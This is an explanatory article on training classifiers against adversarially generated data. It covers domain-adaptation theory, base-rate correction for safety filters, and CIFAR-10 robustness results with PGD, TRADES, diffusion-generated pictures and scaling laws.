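# Training Classifiers on Adversarially Generated Data: Methods, Gains and Assumptions about the Data

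## Classifiers, data distributions and training against a generator

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An email filter sorts messages into spam and ordinary mail, and a chatbot's safety filter sorts requests and replies into harmful and harmless. Developers usually build a classifier from a fixed dataset. They collect examples once, label each one correctly, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. Once in use, the classifier receives inputs that were not in the dataset.

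A classifier will get some inputs wrong, and one remedy is to look for them in advance. In adversarial training, a generator produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that the classifier misclassifies although their correct label is clear. The developer then trains the classifier on these examples with their correct labels. This usually takes many rounds, because an improved classifier makes different mistakes. The generator can be an optimisation procedure that alters the pixels of a photograph, a language model that rewrites text, or a group of people paid for each error they find.

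Whether such examples help a classifier once it is deployed depends on how they relate to the inputs it will receive. Describing that relation exactly requires some probability theory.

### Error on a distribution

A data distribution gives the probability of every pair of an input $x$ and a label $y$ in some setting. The deployment distribution of a chatbot's filter, for instance, covers everything that users will type, each text as often as they type it. The expected error of a classifier $h$ on a distribution $D$ is the probability that $h$ mislabels a pair drawn at random from $D$:

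$$\mathrm{Err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x)\neq y\,]$$

Nobody knows $D$ in full, so developers estimate this number by counting errors on a sample. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, call the two quantities the true risk and the empirical risk. Statistical learning theory shows that the gap between them is small with high probability if the family of classifiers is suitably limited and the sample is large enough. This guarantee requires that the sample come from $D$. Redko and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that has learned from one person's office mailbox. When its owner installs it at home, it marks much of the private mail as spam because the senders, attachments and subjects differ from those at work. The filter's low error at the office was an accurate estimate only for office mail.

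*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which a classifier fits its training data perfectly but is wrong on most of the inputs that occur in use. Twelve evenly spaced points on a line are numbered 0 to 11. The training data contain only the odd points, all labelled 0. Only the even points occur in use, and their correct label is 1. The classifier labels everything to the left of a threshold 1 and everything else 0, and the threshold can be anywhere. A threshold just to the right of point 0 gives a perfect score on the training data but the wrong answer on five of the six points that occur in use. As the points become more numerous and closer together, the share of wrong answers approaches 100 per cent, even though every point in use is right next to a training point. A perfect score on a fixed dataset is therefore not, by itself,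 evidence of how a classifier will perform on inputs that the dataset lacks.

### The game between classifier and generator

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary average error with a worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in the form that most later work uses, and traced that form back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

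$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair $(x,y)$ is an input with its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs from the distribution $D$. The generator's change to the input is $\delta$, and the perturbation set $S$ contains every change that an attacker is assumed to be able to make. For images, $S$ often allows each pixel to change by up to a small fixed amount in either direction. The loss $L$ measures how badly the classifier does on one example. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61.

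The inner part of the formula describes the generator, which searches $S$ for the change to each example that makes the loss largest. If a photograph of a cat has a loss of 0.11 unchanged and 1.61 after the worst allowed change, the loss used for that example is 1.61. The outer part describes the developer adjusting $\theta$ to reduce the average of these worst losses. In practice, training alternates between the two steps on small batches of data. For images, the usual search method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input a little in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the total change within $S$. For text, $x+\delta$ has no obvious meaning, so the generator picks from a set of allowed texts, such as all paraphrases of $x$.

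If the loss stays small for every change in $S$, no attack limited to those changes can fool the classifier. Mądry and colleagues valued the formulation for this reason, since earlier defences had often targeted particular attacks. But the guarantee covers only changes in $S$. It also holds only for inputs from $D$, because the generator starts from those, and it depends on $y$ remaining the correct label after the input has changed.

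Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, points out that for neural networks, the search is not guaranteed to find the worst change. The loss has many separate peaks, and a search that climbs step by step can stop on a lower one. A classifier that withstands every change its generator found may therefore still fail on one that the generator missed. Robey also notes that training for the worst case tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

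The word "adversarial" is also used for a different technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN). *CSC321 Lecture 22*, a set of university lecture slides by Grosse, covers both. A GAN also pairs a generator with a classifier, but the classifier's only task is to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to make images that are hard to tell from real ones. The generator has therefore succeeded if it produces an ordinary, convincing picture of a cat. In adversarial training, that picture is useless if the classifier already labels it "cat", while an odd-looking picture of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" is useful. People generally train a GAN to obtain the generator, whereas they use adversarial training to obtain the classifier.

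### Five assumptions about the data

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on generated examples and finds that its error on them is low. To conclude that the classifier will also do well in use, the developer needs some of the following assumptions.

1. *Coverage*: the generator can produce the kinds of input on which the classifier would fail in use. A generator that writes only English will never show a filter a threat in Finnish.
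2. *Label preservation*: each generated input truly has the label it carries. A language model that rewrites a harmful request to make it subtler may end up with a harmless one, which then enters the training set under the label "harmful".
3. *Closeness of generated to real data*: generated inputs resemble those that occur in use, and occur about as often. A generator may write tidy paragraphs where real users type fragments full of spelling mistakes.
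4. *An unchanged labelling rule*: the same input deserves the same label in training and in use. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine may count as harmful on a homework site for children and as routine on a system for hospital pharmacists.
5. *Matching base rates*: each class makes up the same share of the training data as of the data in use. A training set may be half harmful while one real text in 10,000 is.

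A dataset can have either coverage or closeness without the other. A generated dataset could match real traffic almost perfectly and still contain none of the texts that matter, if those make up only one in 10,000. A generator that produces every known kind of attack in equal amounts may have excellent coverage even though its output looks nothing like real traffic.

In safety work, it is hard to separate failures of label preservation, which are mistakes about single examples, from differences in the labelling rule, which determines what the labels mean. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a filter for language models, examines prompts that the filter flagged but the test set labelled safe. Some of the flags were plain errors, triggered by figurative uses of words like "punish", but a notable portion were on prompts that a reasonable person might well have flagged. In such cases it is unclear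 whether anyone made a mistake or whether two people applied different rules.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither a better learning method nor more data can remove the need for such assumptions. In their setting, the learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled inputs from a target distribution, and is evaluated by its error on the target. For adversarial training, the source is the training data, including the generator's output, and the target is the deployment distribution.

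They studied three conditions: that the labelling rule is the same in both distributions ("covariate shift"), that the inputs are similarly distributed, and that some classifier available to the learner does well on both distributions. The first condition combined with only one of the other two is not enough. In each case there are distributions for which every learner, whatever its sample sizes, faces some labelling rule under which, with probability at least one half, it will be wrong on at least half of the target inputs, which is no better than random guessing when there are two classes.

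The points on the line are enough to sketch the proof. The learner sees odd points, all with the label 0, and even points without labels. There are two possible worlds, one in which every even point has the label 1 and another in which every even point has the label 0. The learner's data are the same in both worlds, and the labelling rule does not change between source and target in either, because no point occurs in both source and target. Any even point that the learner's classifier gets right in one world it gets wrong in the other, so its two error rates on the even points add up to 1, and in at least one world the error is a half or more. More odd points would not help. For the same reason, without some extra assumption, a million more examples from a generator do not help with the kinds of input that it never produces.

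The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a learner may still do well. Many do in practice, because real distributions are related in ways that the construction avoids. An earlier result of Ben-David and others shows that two conditions are together sufficient for a learner to do well: the distributions have similar inputs, and some single classifier does well on both.

A natural remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can either remove a classifier's errors on the target or cause them. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0, and all the target inputs lie above 0.9. The best single threshold on the training data is 0.7, with everything above it classified as 0. If the target labels are 1, as in the training data above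 0.9, this classifier is always wrong on the target. Giving more weight to the examples above 0.9 moves the threshold to the far right and removes the error. But if the rule has changed and the target labels are 0, the unweighted classifier is always right on the target and the reweighted one is always wrong. The learner receives the same data in both cases. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that there is nothing to reweight when the training data contain no examples from the target region, and describes this situation as typical of modern high-dimensional problems.

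Ben-David and Urner later reached a harsher result in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. They found that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the space of possible inputs grows, although most of them can be unlabelled. A learner can get round the theorem if it is allowed to decline to return a classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes methods that must either return a classifier with low error on the target or reject the target sample. The theorem also doesn't apply when the learner has labelled examples from the target, which is a good reason to collect some.

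### Error rates and rare classes

Mismatched base rates are the easiest of these problems to repair, and overlooking them can be expensive. It helps to count two kinds of mistake separately. The false positive rate of a safety filter is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through, and recall is the share that it catches, or one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. Since a filter can reach high precision by flagging only a few blatant cases, *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, reports it together with recall. The F1 score combines them in one number:

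$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The filter in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) gives a realistic false positive rate. Averaged over seven sets of benign prompts it flagged fewer than 1.5 per cent, though on one of them, a collection of everyday instructions, the figure lay between about 3 and 6 per cent depending on the underlying model. Take a filter that flags 1.5 per cent of harmless texts and suppose that it catches 90 per cent of harmful ones. Here is how it does on two mixtures of the same kinds of text:

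| Measure | Half the texts harmful | 1 text in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.01 |

A million real texts include 100 harmful ones. The filter catches 90 of these and also flags about 15,000 harmless texts. Accuracy would be a poor guide here too, since a filter that flags nothing is right 99.99 per cent of the time. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), filters in use often need a false positive rate below 1 per cent, and a gain in overall accuracy can hide a loss in that range. In the paper's tests, letting a safety classifier reason before it answered raised its overall accuracy but lowered its recall at a false positive rate of 1 per cent from 40.0 to 13.8 per cent.

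The same arithmetic applies to a single score. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts gives a text a score of 0.9. If its scores are accurate as probabilities, nine in ten texts with that score in that mixture are harmful, so the score is nine times as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones. If only the proportion of harmful texts changes, to 1 in 10,000, there are 9,999 harmless texts for every harmful one. The odds that a text with this score is harmful are then 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09 per cent.

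In general, with $p$ for the score, $b$ for the share of harmful texts in training, and $p'$ and $b'$ for the corresponding numbers in use, the correction is easiest to write in odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\;\times\;\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

In the example this is $9 \times (1/9{,}999)/1$. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) derive equivalent formulas from Bayes' theorem.

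The developer can apply it by correcting each score, by moving the threshold on the original scores, or by reweighting the training examples. To flag only texts that are more likely harmful than not, the threshold has to rise from 0.5 to 0.9999. If letting a harmful text through is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of about 1 per cent justifies a flag, and the threshold falls to about 0.99. Reweighting gives each example a weight equal to the ratio of its class's new base rate to the old one, which here is 0.0002 for each harmful text and 1.9998 for each harmless one. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and adjusting the decisions afterwards, at least for the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time, on which rebalancing the training data has little effect.

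The correction does not make the classifier better at telling harmful from harmless. It keeps all scores in the same order, so the usual measure of ranking quality does not change, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes. It also does not fix inaccurate scores. If the score of 0.9 should have been 0.95, the corrected probability should have been 0.19 per cent, about twice what the correction gave.

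The new base rate is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They correct the scores using a guess at the base rate, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. In a test on artificial data, the classifier was trained on equal classes and the true share was 10 per cent. The method estimated 14.7 per cent, and the correction raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent. That gain is useful, but an error of nearly five percentage points would be far larger than a true share of 0.01 per cent. For very rare classes, it is probably necessary to label a large sample of real data, or at least the part that scores highest.

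The formula also requires the distribution of examples within each class to be the same in training and in use. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate this with pneumonia. An outbreak makes the disease more common but doesn't change how an infected lung looks on an X-ray, so a correction for the new base rate is sound. Adversarially generated data may not meet this requirement, because the generator selects harmful texts that are hard to recognise. The factor of nine in the example describes the harmful texts in the training set. For harmful texts written by real users, the factor could be two, or it could be ninety, and then the same score would mean 0.9 per cent. Adjusting the base rate would not reveal which factor is correct.

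## Image classifiers trained on perturbed and generated pictures

Researchers have measured adversarial training most thoroughly on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph shows an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. These ten classes are equally common in both parts, so classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 do not need the base-rate corrections that a safety filter needs.

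A picture consists of 3,072 brightness values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. In the usual perturbation set, the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the full range. People often fail to notice such a change. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 and call it an $\ell_\infty$ limit because it restricts the largest change to any single value.

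RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers under attack, includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison. It labels 94.78 per cent of the unchanged test pictures correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0 under attack within the 8/255 limit.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The generator in most of this work is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change $\delta^{(0)}$ within the perturbation set $S$ and then repeats one update, which Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, write essentially as follows:

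$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(k)},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ has one entry for each brightness value. The entry is positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if raising it would lower the loss. The sign function discards the size of the entry, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\mathrm{proj}_S$ then moves any value past the limit back to the limit. The procedure has "descent" in its name because it descends on the negative loss, which is equivalent to climbing the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten updates with $\alpha = 2/255$ for each training picture, which is common practice on CIFAR-10.

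A picture with three brightness values is enough to follow the search by hand. Suppose a classifier knows only "cat" and "dog", and computes a score $z$ that it turns into a probability of "cat" with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The unchanged picture shows a cat and has a score of 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.90 and a loss of 0.11. Raising the first value by 1 lowers the score by 0.10, raising the second increases it by 0.15, and raising the third lowers it by 0.05. The harmful directions are therefore up, down and up. With a step of 2 and a limit of 8, a search might run like this:

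| | Change to the three values | Score | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | +3, −5, +2 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| After update 1 | +5, −7, +4 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| After update 2 | +7, −8, +6 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| After update 3 | +8, −8, +8 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The second update would have taken the second value to −9, so the projection returned it to −8. After the third update, every value is at its limit and the classifier labels the cat a dog. The third value affects the score only a third as much as the second, yet it moves just as far. That is the right choice for this perturbation set because each value has its own limit, regardless of how far the others move.

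In this toy classifier, the harmful directions stay the same, so the search finds the worst change exactly. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, so PGD computes a new gradient after every update and may still miss the worst change. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, training with ten PGD updates takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

### TRADES and ordinary accuracy

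Training only on perturbed pictures tends to lower accuracy on unchanged ones. Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss called TRADES in 2019 that lets the developer set the balance:

$$L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta\in S}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged picture. In the second, $p_\theta(x)$ is the set of probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term is zero if no permitted change affects the classifier's output. For the cat above, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45, which gives a divergence of about 0.45. With $\beta = 5$, the total loss is about $0.11 + 5\times 0.45$, or 2.4, nearly all of it from the change in the classifier's output.

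The second term does not contain the label $y$, and a classifier that gave every picture the same probabilities would make that term zero. Only the first term prevents this. Up to a point, raising $\beta$ normally increases robustness and lowers ordinary accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tried values from 2 to 8 on a network that also trained on a million generated pictures. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 62.32 to 63.35 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.46 to 91.12 per cent. Raising it further to 8 lowered both.

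### AutoAttack and weak generators

Robust accuracy measured with a single attack is only an upper limit, because an attack can miss changes that would fool the classifier. The standard test is therefore AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks on every test picture. Some are improved versions of PGD and use the classifier's gradients, while others use only its outputs. A picture counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. Bartoldson and colleagues note that PGD with 40 updates usually gives a robust accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack, so the extra attacks make only a small difference for classifiers of this kind.

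RobustBench accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation of their own when they label a picture. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without removing the errors. For example, a classifier that rounds its input coarsely has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD, a gradient-based attack, has no direction to follow even though a change that fools the classifier still exists. The leaderboard also lists several published defences whose robust accuracy turned out to be close to zero, including a 2019 method that restricted the network's internal representations and scored 0.28 per cent.

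Even AutoAttack can overstate a classifier's robustness. In the RobustBench table as of April 2026, the classifier MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10 per cent. RobustBench ranks classifiers by their lowest known score, so MeanSparse placed second.

The strength of the generator is just as important in training. Several groups tried replacing PGD with a neural network that learns to produce the perturbations. A trained network can output a perturbation in one pass, so this promised to be faster and perhaps to give more varied perturbations. But the network has to learn a rule that works for all pictures, whereas PGD runs a new search for each one. If the generator stops finding errors, the training loss falls in the same way whether the classifier has become robust or the generator is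 poor. A developer who then tests with the same generator will get a good score that doesn't show whether the classifier is robust.

On RobustBench, a 2019 method that learned to generate diverse attacks has a robust accuracy of 34.95 per cent, compared with 44.04 per cent for the classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with plain PGD. The comparison is unfair to the learned method because its classifier was a much smaller network. A later method, LAS-AT, kept PGD and trained a network only to choose its settings, such as the step size. It reached 57.61 per cent with a large classifier. A network of the same size and type had reached 57.14 per cent in 2020 with ordinary PGD and no added data, and Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07 per cent in 2021 by also pasting parts of the training pictures into one another. So far, learning the perturbations has improved robust accuracy much less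 than adding pictures has.

### Robust overfitting

In 2020 the best result without added data was 57.14 per cent. Progress had slowed by then, partly because of robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described that year. In ordinary training, developers can usually continue for as long as they like without harming performance on new pictures. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test pictures peaks and then falls quickly, while robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising.

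Wang and colleagues report results for a medium-sized network trained for 400 epochs, each covering as many pictures as the original training set contains. Robust accuracy peaked at 54.37 per cent at epoch 91 and fell to 45.29 per cent by the end. By then the gap in robust accuracy between training and test pictures was nearly 60 points. Ordinary accuracy on the test pictures fell only from 84.55 to 82.59 per cent, so a developer tracking only that measure would have missed most of the decline in robust accuracy.

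The standard remedy for robust overfitting is to test regularly on held-out pictures and keep the network from the best epoch. This preserves the highest robust accuracy reached during training but does not increase it. The cause of the overfitting is still disputed, but a widely held explanation is that 50,000 pictures are too few, because learning to be robust takes more data than learning to be accurate. In support of this, Rebuffi and colleagues show that robust overfitting disappears when the training set also includes 500,000 pictures from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. The 2020 record for robust accuracy with such additional pictures was 65.87 per cent, almost nine points above the record without them.

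### Generated pictures

Half a million suitable photographs are not always available. Rebuffi and colleagues asked whether pictures from a generative model trained only on the original 50,000 could replace them. The model generates new pictures, and PGD then perturbs them just as it perturbs the real ones.

The researchers compared a GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can therefore make new ones from pure noise, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses pictures and reconstructs them. Each model generated a million pictures. To see how useful these might be, the researchers took 10,000 from each model and found the closest match to each picture among the training set, the test set and the other generated pictures. Ideally, the match would be as likely to come from the test set as from the training set, and would not be another generated picture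 too often.

| Source of pictures | Nearest to a training picture | Nearest to a test picture | Nearest to another from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.7% | 5.8% | 87.5% |
| GAN | 11.5% | 10.5% | 78.0% |
| Diffusion model | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% |
| Extra real photographs | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% |

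The gains in robust accuracy followed the same order among the generative models. On a medium-sized network, with the best mixture of real and generated pictures for each model, the diffusion pictures added 6.29 points, the GAN's 1.55 and the autoencoder's 1.07. Only the diffusion pictures prevented robust overfitting, and training on a million of them alone gave better results than training on the 50,000 real pictures alone. On a large network, generated pictures raised robust accuracy from 57.14 to 63.58 per cent, and combining them with CutMix raised it to 64.20 per cent. The generative model had no information beyond the original training set, so it is not obvious why its pictures help. The theory of proxy distributions, discussed next, offers a partial explanation.

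A follow-up the same year used 100 million diffusion pictures and reached 66.10 per cent. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) reports that generating those pictures took more than 99 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a newer, faster diffusion model and mostly the same training procedure. They reached 70.69 per cent with 50 million pictures and a large network.

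The new model's pictures have a lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) than the old one's, though they look no better to a person. FID measures how much the statistics of a set of generated pictures differ from those of real ones. Wang and colleagues varied it by changing the number of denoising steps. A million pictures made in 5 steps had an FID of 35.54 and gave a robust accuracy of 57.78 per cent. At 10 steps the FID was 2.48 and the accuracy 62.81 per cent, and at 20 steps they were 1.82 and 63.35 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came between 5 and 10 steps, from removing obviously poor pictures.

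Generated pictures also need labels. In the 2021 experiments, the diffusion model produced pictures without regard to class, and a classifier labelled them afterwards. Wang and colleagues instead gave the model a class for each picture and used that class as the label. To build their set of one million pictures, they generated five million and kept the 20 per cent of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Generating pictures by class raised robust accuracy from 62.45 to 63.35 per cent. Better labels may explain some of this gain, but the pictures generated by class also had a slightly lower (better) FID.

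Closeness to real pictures may not be what makes generated ones useful. Ouyang and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical model in which each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Generated data helped most when its two clouds were further apart than the real ones in the direction that matters for robustness. Choosing only the highest-scoring fifth of the pictures would similarly make the classes more distinct than they are in real data.

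Generated pictures may also help because the generative model was trained on extra data. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of pictures, Wang and colleagues found that adding a million pictures from a diffusion model trained only on that set raised robust accuracy from 21.56 to 23.40 per cent. With a model trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, which includes Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy reached 31.30 per cent. Most of this larger gain presumably comes from the additional photographs used to train the model. Extra data doesn't affect the CIFAR-10 results, because their diffusion models were trained only on CIFAR-10's training pictures.

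### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90 per cent

After these results it was natural to ask how far more pictures and larger networks could go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the resulting losses, of which the simplest that takes quality into account is

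$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B'}{D^{b}} + E'$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. $E'$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the FID of the pictures, and worse pictures make $E'$ larger.

According to the formulas, the previous record-holder had used too large a network and too few pictures. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59 per cent. A larger run with 300 million generated pictures reached 73.71 per cent, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.68 per cent. That classifier was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and all ten of the highest entries used generated pictures in some way. Another network, trained only on generated pictures, reached 71.7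 per cent, so the real photographs were almost unnecessary once the diffusion model had learned from them.

The formulas also predict that robust accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality and an unlimited network. Getting near that level would take some $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which is hundreds of millions of times the computation of the record run and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This extrapolation is too long to be trusted much as a forecast of what is possible. It also describes only one training method and one family of networks, and a better method would follow a different curve.

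Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that the record classifier got wrong. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these pictures. The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 pictures were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly matched their original labels. In 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, for instance because the attack had changed a horse until it looked like another animal.

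Some perturbations in this set change a picture's correct label, although researchers had chosen the set because it seemed too small for that to happen. This apparently affects about 7 per cent of the test pictures, at least when the attacker targets a robust classifier. In related experiments by others, perturbations that fool a robust network mislead people more often than those that fool an ordinary network, which rarely do. These results suggest that a robust classifier does not respond to the faint patterns that people also ignore, so an attack on it has to alter the visible shape of the object.

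If people had labelled the remaining 7,371 pictures perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46 per cent. This is very close to the predicted ceiling, but the agreement may be partly luck. The sample was only three people, all from the team that proposed the explanation. They also mislabelled some of the unchanged pictures, so the 25-point drop in their accuracy on the attacked versions is measured from a starting point below 100 per cent. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people. It is harder to dispute that some of the pictures are invalid. When these are excluded, the record classifier's robust accuracy is 79.49 per cent and the human figure is 96.46 per cent.

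Invalid pictures are probably a problem in training too. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that PGD produces some during training. The classifier then learns to call a picture "horse" when a person would call it something else, and a developer who looks only at the benchmark would count this as robustness.

### Using what the diffusion model has learned

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) use a diffusion model's internal representations as well as the pictures it generates. These representations are long lists of numbers that the model's inner layers compute to describe a picture while removing noise from it. They found that a simple classifier built on these representations withstands small perturbations better than an ordinarily trained network, but fails against larger ones.

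Their method, diffusion representation alignment, adds a term to the TRADES loss. For each training picture, the frozen diffusion model computes a representation of a slightly noisy version, and the classifier computes one of a version perturbed by PGD. A small additional network converts the classifier's representation to the diffusion model's format, and the new term rewards similarity between the two. This trains the classifier to represent the attacked picture much as the diffusion model represents the original. After training, the developer discards the diffusion model and the small network, so labelling a picture takes no more computation than before.

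| Dataset and network | Generated pictures | Ordinary accuracy, without → with alignment | Robust accuracy, without → with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
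| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 4 million | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

The ImageNet rows use larger photographs, a limit of 4/255 and networks pretrained on other pictures, so their figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rises by 2.4 points without generated pictures and by 0.5 to 1 point with them. The representations and the pictures come from the same model and evidently contain some of the same information, but even 50 million pictures do not provide all the useful information in the model. Ordinary accuracy rises in every row.

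One control experiment shows that the diffusion model's training matters. Huang and colleagues trained the same inner network to classify noisy pictures rather than remove the noise, and used its representations in the same way. With a million generated pictures, robust accuracy was 62.62 per cent, lower than with no alignment.

### Perturbing compared with adding pictures

The records make it hard to see which ingredient did what, since network size, training time and data all changed between them:

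| Classifier | Generated pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2020 without added data | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

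Wang and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, varying only the number of generated pictures and keeping the network and the number of training steps fixed. Robust accuracy at the best epoch was 54.37 per cent with no generated pictures, 58.85 per cent with 100,000, 63.35 per cent with a million and 64.53 per cent with 50 million. Perturbation thus accounts for the first 54 points and the generated pictures for about 10 more, most of which come from the first million.

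The remaining gain comes from training for longer, which the extra pictures make possible. With 20 million of them, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69 to 67.31 per cent. Without them, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.57 to 53.13 per cent. PGD also perturbs the generated pictures, so they might not produce the same gain without it.

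### Changes that the benchmark leaves out

All these percentages depend on two conditions. The first is that the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures and were selected and labelled in the same way, which ensures that the two sets are similar and share a labelling rule and base rates. The second is that the attacker changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. Neither condition is likely to hold for a camera on a street, where the light changes and an attacker can put a sticker on a sign.

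Even a modest change to the second condition has a large effect. An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the combined size of all changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. With a limit of 0.5, on a scale where full brightness is 1, an attacker may change a single value by about 128 of the 255 levels, or four values by about 64 each. PGD with a limit of 8 never produces changes this large during training. Huang and colleagues report that the 70.69 per cent classifier of Wang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 69.78 per cent against this attacker. A classifier of the same design that trained against $\ell_2$ changes reaches 84.86 per cent, so training on the wrong perturbation set lowered robust accuracy by 15 points.

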